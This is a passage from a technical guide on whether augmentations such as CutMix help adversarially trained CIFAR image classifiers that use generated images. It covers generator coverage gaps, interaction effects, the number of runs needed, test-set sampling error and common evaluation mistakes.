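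A second reason is that real photographs repeat more often in the largest runs than in smaller ones, even though generated images seldom repeat. Pad-and-crop with flips can make 81 × 2 = 162 versions of a photograph. If the photograph is used 400 times, each version appears about 2.5 times, and at 1,250 uses it appears nearly eight times. Each repeat applies a different attack to the same picture. Applying a stronger augmentation only to the real images would restore some variety and leave at least 80% of the batch unchanged.

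The gain from this is probably small, though. In the run with 20 million images, each photograph appeared about 480 times and test accuracy still didn't fall. The photographs may not even be essential at this scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on 300 million generated images and no real ones, and it reached 71.7%, a percentage point above Wang and colleagues' best.

#### Gaps in the generator

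A generator may rarely or never produce some kinds of image, and drawing more images from it won't supply them. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on one million generated images alone, then measured robust accuracy on both the CIFAR-10 test set and new images from the same generator. With BigGAN, robust accuracy was 43.34% on the test set and 51.61 points higher on new BigGAN images. The network had learned BigGAN's images very well, and more of them would hardly have helped it classify photographs. With DDPM, the gap was only 5.74 points.

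EDM makes better images than DDPM, so its gap is probably smaller, but Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that some gap remains even with the best generators. They fitted a formula for the loss that includes a part that remains however large the network or the number of images. That part is 0.56 for images from PFGM++, one of their three best generators, and 0.48 for a perfect generator. By their conversion from loss to accuracy, the difference is about six points of robust accuracy. A second version of the formula gives 0.55 and 0.52, or about two points. Both versions extrapolate far beyond any network they trained, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

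Augmentation probably cannot fill these gaps. CutMix rearranges pieces of existing images, so if a generator never produces a frog seen from below, CutMix composites of its images won't show one either. Gowal and colleagues measured how much of the test set different groups of images cover. Images augmented with Cutout, MixUp, CutMix, AutoAugment or RandAugment scored between 45.24% and 45.78%, below the 52.27% for unaltered training photographs. The measure is crude, but it gives no sign that any of these augmentations supplies missing content.

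Using several generators is a more direct remedy, because they may not all miss the same things. Coverage is 33.76% for VDVAE, 39.06% for BigGAN, 48.29% for StyleGAN2 and 49.10% for DDPM. Bartoldson and colleagues' best run mixed images from EDM, PFGM++ and Discriminator Guidance. They also changed the network size and the number of images, so their result doesn't show how much the mixing contributed.

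#### Where a gain is most likely

CutMix can help for reasons other than a shortage of images, for instance by keeping the network from becoming too confident. The best evidence that this benefit could persist with more generated images comes from settings other than the usual benchmark, CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit. With one million DDPM images, CutMix raised the AutoAttack score of Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16 by about 2 points under the ℓ2 limit and by 1.15 points on CIFAR-100, compared with about 0.6 on the usual benchmark. Wang and colleagues later trained the same architecture with 50 million EDM images in the ℓ2 and CIFAR-100 settings, reaching 84.86% and 42.67% respectively, but they used only pad-and-crop and flips, not CutMix.

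CIFAR-100 seems a better candidate for CutMix than CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. It has few photographs per class, and robust accuracy is still so low that both model capacity and a lack of variety in the training images could be limiting it. If capacity is the main limit, CutMix could reduce robust accuracy even on a WRN-70-16. But if CutMix doesn't help on CIFAR-100 with tens of millions of generated images, it is unlikely to help much on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, where it had less potential to help.

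## How to test whether an augmentation helps a given recipe

The effect of an augmentation depends on the network, the dataset, the attack limit and the generator, so published results can't establish whether it will help a new recipe. Finding out requires training that recipe with and without the augmentation. The difference is usually under one percentage point, and chance, uneven tuning or a weak attack can each produce a difference of that size.

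### Four arms

1. Fix the generated set. Draw, label and filter the images once, and use the same files and the same share of real images in every run that includes them.
2. Set aside some real training images for validation.
3. Train four versions of the recipe, or arms: with neither the augmentation nor generated images, with the augmentation alone, with generated images alone, and with both. An arm without the augmentation still uses pad-and-crop with flips.
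4. In each arm, tune the schedule length and the decay rate τ on the validation images. Tune the strength of the augmentation in the two arms that use it. Give every arm a similar tuning budget.
5. Retrain each arm with its chosen settings from several new random seeds.
6. Run AutoAttack on the final networks with all 10,000 test images, and record which images each network classifies correctly under attack.

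Tuning τ takes almost no extra compute. Training never uses the averaged weights, so a single run can maintain five averages with different values of τ, to be compared afterwards on the validation images. Tuning the schedule length requires separate runs, because a cosine schedule depends on the total number of epochs.

The usual 1,024 validation images are too few for choosing between similar settings, because their sampling error is about 1.5 points and most settings change the score by only a few tenths of a point. Holding out 5,000 images reduces the error to 0.7 points but leaves every run in the comparison with a tenth fewer real images to train on. With either size, it makes sense to change a setting only when the validation score clearly improves.

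The same limit applies to the final test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on only 1,024 images per network, which is enough to detect large differences but not a difference of half a point.

### The interaction between augmentation and generated images

Let N, A, G and B be the robust accuracies with neither, with the augmentation alone, with generated images alone, and with both. The interaction is the gain from both minus the two single gains:

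I = (B − N) − (A − N) − (G − N) = B − A − G + N

The same number, I, also equals (B − G) − (A − N), which is the augmentation's gain with generated images minus its gain without them. If I is zero, the gains from augmentation and generated images add up. If I is negative, they overlap, and if it is positive, each method makes the other more useful.

Three of the CIFAR-10 comparisons with DDPM images from Rebuffi and colleagues' preprint show why the sign of I is not enough for a decision:

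| Attack limit and network | CutMix gain without DDPM images (A − N) | CutMix gain with them (B − G) | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, WRN-28-10 | 3.06 | 0.00 | −3.06 |
| ℓ2, WRN-28-10 | 3.56 | 1.32 | −2.24 |
| ℓ2, WRN-70-16 | 2.16 | 2.07 | −0.09 |

In the second row, CutMix adds 1.32 points even though the interaction is strongly negative. Whether to use the augmentation depends only on B − G. The two arms without generated images are for checking whether the code can reproduce a known gain and measuring how much of that gain the generated images replace.

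### How many runs each arm needs

Two runs of the same recipe give different scores. To detect a true gap of d points between two arms, each arm needs about

n ≥ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, that both arms have the same known σ, that every network faces the same test images, and that the experimenter planned this one comparison in advance.

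Wang and colleagues' five baseline runs had a standard deviation σ of 0.12 points. With that σ, detecting a gap of 0.2 points takes 2 × 0.0144 × 7.85 / 0.04 = 5.7 runs, so six per arm. In practice, σ has to be estimated from the runs themselves, which adds about one run per arm. The interaction combines four noisy averages instead of two, so detecting it takes about twice as many runs per arm.

| Gap or margin (points) | Runs per arm, σ known | Runs per arm, σ estimated | Runs per arm for an interaction of this size | Runs per arm to show that any gap is smaller |
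|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 24 | 46 | 26 |

The interaction can be as large as two or three points, so it is often easier to detect than you would expect from these numbers. But runs without generated images tend to vary more. Rebuffi and colleagues measured deviations of 0.24 and 0.39 points in such runs, so the 0.12 figure doesn't apply to all four arms.

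#### Is 0.12 the right deviation?

Five runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If scores are normally distributed, a measured deviation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value from 0.07 to 0.34. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a deviation of 0.15 points under PGD across five runs of a ResNet-18 on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained their baseline ten times and found a deviation of 0.23 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.25 with extra photographs. At σ = 0.25, detecting a gap of 0.2 points takes 26 runs per arm, compared with seven at σ = 0.12.

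The augmentation may also change σ, the standard deviation between runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) removed either augmentation or 80% of the training images from ordinary CIFAR-10 training. Each change lowered accuracy to about 87.5%, but removing augmentation left 3.5 times as much variance between runs. It is therefore better to measure σ both with and without the augmentation than to reuse an estimate from elsewhere.

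A pilot experiment can supply the estimate, but using it directly tends to give too few runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, tested this on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in seed. They used five pilot runs per method and planned for an 80% chance of success. The main experiment succeeded 66% of the time when they put the pilot's deviation straight into their formula, and 80% of the time when they used an upper confidence bound on the variance instead. For two arms with five pilot runs each, their bound multiplies the pooled deviation by about 1.3 and the number of runs by 1.7. They advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final comparison.

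Using the same seeds in both arms probably doesn't reduce the noise. In another of Knopov and Shvai's experiments, two networks trained by different methods gave scores that correlated at 0.878 when they shared a seed and 0.876 when they didn't.

#### Showing that an augmentation makes no difference

A gap may not be statistically significant only because there were too few runs. Claiming that an augmentation has no practical effect requires choosing a margin in advance, say 0.2 points, and showing that the entire 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin of zero. The last column of the table gives the number of runs this equivalence test needs if the true gap is zero. Knopov and Shvai's formula gives only four runs for a margin of 0.3, but they recommend at least five because the formula is unreliable below that.

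Wang and colleagues' comparison of augmentations used five baseline runs and one run of each alternative. If σ is the same for all of them, the 90% interval for each gap is the measured gap plus or minus 0.28 points. The interval is −0.82 to −0.26 for CutMix and −0.33 to +0.23 for Cutout. Cutout may well be harmless, but one run isn't enough to show that its effect is below 0.2 points.

### The error from having only 10,000 test images

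A network with 63.35% robust accuracy on 10,000 test images has a sampling error of √(0.6335 × 0.3665 / 10,000), or 0.48 points. This is how much the score would vary if someone drew a new set of test images. The deviation between runs is a quarter of that, 0.12 points, because every run is tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one network is usually hard for the next.

For a comparison on a fixed test set, the sample-size formula should include only the variation between runs. Adding the test set's sampling error would raise the number of runs needed per arm to detect a 0.2-point gap from six to 97. Without that error, the conclusion applies only to the 10,000 images in the test set and may not hold on new images from the same source.

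Comparing the networks image by image helps to answer it. Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. If the networks disagree on D images, the standard error of the difference is about √D images. Take two networks that withstand the attack on 6,335 and 6,281 images, the scores of Wang and colleagues' baseline and CutMix network:

| Comparison | Standard error (points) | The 0.54-point gap in standard errors |
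|---|---|---|
| Separate test sets | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| Same images, 1,776 disagreements | 0.42 | 1.3 |
| Same images, 288 disagreements | 0.17 | 3.2 |

The 1,776 comes from Rebuffi and colleagues' snapshots of a single CutMix run. Each snapshot failed on average on 888 images that two others got right, so any two must disagree on about twice that many. Weight averaging, which those snapshots did not use, should reduce disagreement. With several runs per arm, one can calculate the share of each arm's runs that get an image right, subtract one arm's share from the other's for each image, and take the standard error over the 10,000 differences.

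The number of disagreements can also be used to check σ. Suppose a share ε of runs fail on a given image. Two runs then disagree on it with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and if errors on different images are independent, the image adds ε(1 − ε) to the variance of the total number of failures. So if two runs of the same recipe disagree on D images, σ should be about √(D/2) images. In Jordan's fully trained networks, the measured standard deviation was 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 expected under independence. In networks that had trained too briefly, it was much higher than predicted, so √(D/2) is best treated as a lower limit.

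A σ of 0.12 points corresponds to 288 disagreements between two networks. If two of Wang and colleagues' networks disagreed on 1,776 images, σ would be at least 0.30 points. They don't report the number of disagreements, but anyone with two baseline networks can count them. A count well above 288 would mean that the table of runs is too optimistic.

### How such a test goes wrong

| Mistake | Error in the augmentation's measured gain |
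|---|---|
| Applying the augmentation after the attack | too low |
| Tuning τ for the baseline only | too low |
| Stopping training too soon | too low |
| Using a weak attack when labels are smoothed or mixed | too high |
| Choosing the stopping epoch on test images | too high if only the augmented arm does it; otherwise it favours the arm that fluctuates more |
| Comparing with a published baseline trained differently | either sign |
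| Reporting the best of several seeds or augmentations | too high |

Augmenting images after the attack weakens the adversarial examples that the network learns from. A weight-averaging decay rate τ chosen for pad-and-crop averages over too few training steps for CutMix, at least without generated images.

A schedule is too short if robust accuracy is still rising at the end, but levelling off doesn't prove that it was long enough, because every run levels off under a cosine schedule as the learning rate approaches zero. In Wang and colleagues' 800-epoch run with 20 million generated images, the last epoch was no better than the checkpoint chosen on held-out images (65.63% against 65.66%), but a 1,600-epoch run reached 67.14%. A much better test is to double the schedule both with and without the augmentation. If the gap then moves in the augmentation's favour, the original schedule was too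 short for it.

#### Weak attacks and unstable runs

Softer labels can make gradient-based attacks less effective without making the network more robust. The effect is extreme in ordinary training. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), MixUp raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 6.1% to 30.8%, but under five-step PGD only from 0.0% to 0.5%. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that attacks with restarts removed nearly all the apparent robustness of a label-smoothed network. In adversarial training, the overestimate of robustness is smaller but still matters. For Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16 trained without generated images, CutMix adds 3.26 points of accuracy under the first stage of AutoAttack but 2.87 under the full test.

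TRADES can also occasionally produce a network whose robustness PGD overestimates. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in their random seed. A normal run scored 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, while an unstable one scored 28.72% and 10.42%. With batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, this instability occurred in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. It was also less common with larger batches.

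An experimenter who selects runs by PGD accuracy would prefer the unstable network, and one such network among an arm's five runs could lower the arm's average AutoAttack accuracy by two points. This risk matters most when the experimenter lowers β to gain clean accuracy. A simple warning sign is much lower accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack than under PGD. The unstable network scored 12.15% under Square Attack.

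#### Unfair selection and unfair baselines

Choosing the stopping epoch on test images inflates the score of any training run whose accuracy fluctuates between epochs. The effect is small with a million EDM images. In Wang and colleagues' baseline run, the highest PGD accuracy at any point was 64.67%, compared with 64.61% at the epoch chosen on held-out images. Without generated images, robust overfitting makes the choice of epoch matter more, so choosing it on test images favours pad-and-crop over CutMix.

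Selecting the luckiest result does more harm. If five augmentations have no effect and each gets one run, the best of the five will still score about 0.14 points above the true average when σ = 0.12. A lucky seed also doesn't usually produce a better network. Jordan trained 60,000 networks and ranked them on half of the CIFAR-10 test set, and the top quarter were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, also warn against treating the seed as a setting to tune. They studied robustness that a program can prove, which varied far more between seeds than robustness under attack does in the experiments here.

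Comparing against published baselines can be misleading by more than any of these. Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 60.73% with CutMix and DDPM images, while Wang and colleagues' reached 63.35% with pad-and-crop and EDM images. Attributing the whole 2.62-point gap to CutMix would overstate its effect, since the loss from CutMix within Wang and colleagues' own recipe was 0.54 points.

### An order of trials for a small budget

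At Wang and colleagues' reported speed, training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs takes 23 hours on four A100 GPUs, or 92 GPU-hours. A WRN-70-16 takes nearly six times as many. Twelve runs in each of four arms would take about 4,400 GPU-hours even with the smaller network, before any tuning. The order recommended below is based on the published evidence, but nobody has tested it as a procedure.

1. Choose the network, dataset and attack limit that matter for the final use. A smaller network is a risky substitute, because the effect of CutMix can depend on network size.
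2. Train one network with the augmentation and one without it, on real images alone. For CutMix on a WRN-28-10 with weight averaging, the gain should be about three points. If it is below one point, look for a fault in the code or the settings before going further.
3. Add the generated images and train two networks per arm, keeping several weight averages in each run. Test all four with AutoAttack and count the disagreements between the two baseline networks to get a lower limit for σ.
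4. If the augmented arm is behind, double the schedule once in both arms. For CutMix or MixUp, also try one run without label smoothing, since the mixed labels are already soft. If the augmentation is still more than half a point behind, drop it.
5. Otherwise, decide on the smallest gain worth having, look up or recalculate the number of runs, and train that many new networks in the two arms with generated images. Don't stop early because the gap looks good.

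Steps 2 to 4 take at most nine runs, two of them twice as long as the rest. With σ = 0.12 and a target of 0.2 points, step 5 takes another 14 runs on the original schedule, for a total of about 2,300 GPU-hours. Someone who can train only two networks per arm can expect to detect a gap of about a third of a point at best, and only if σ is 0.12. Clean accuracy is worth recording throughout because it can improve even where robust accuracy doesn't.
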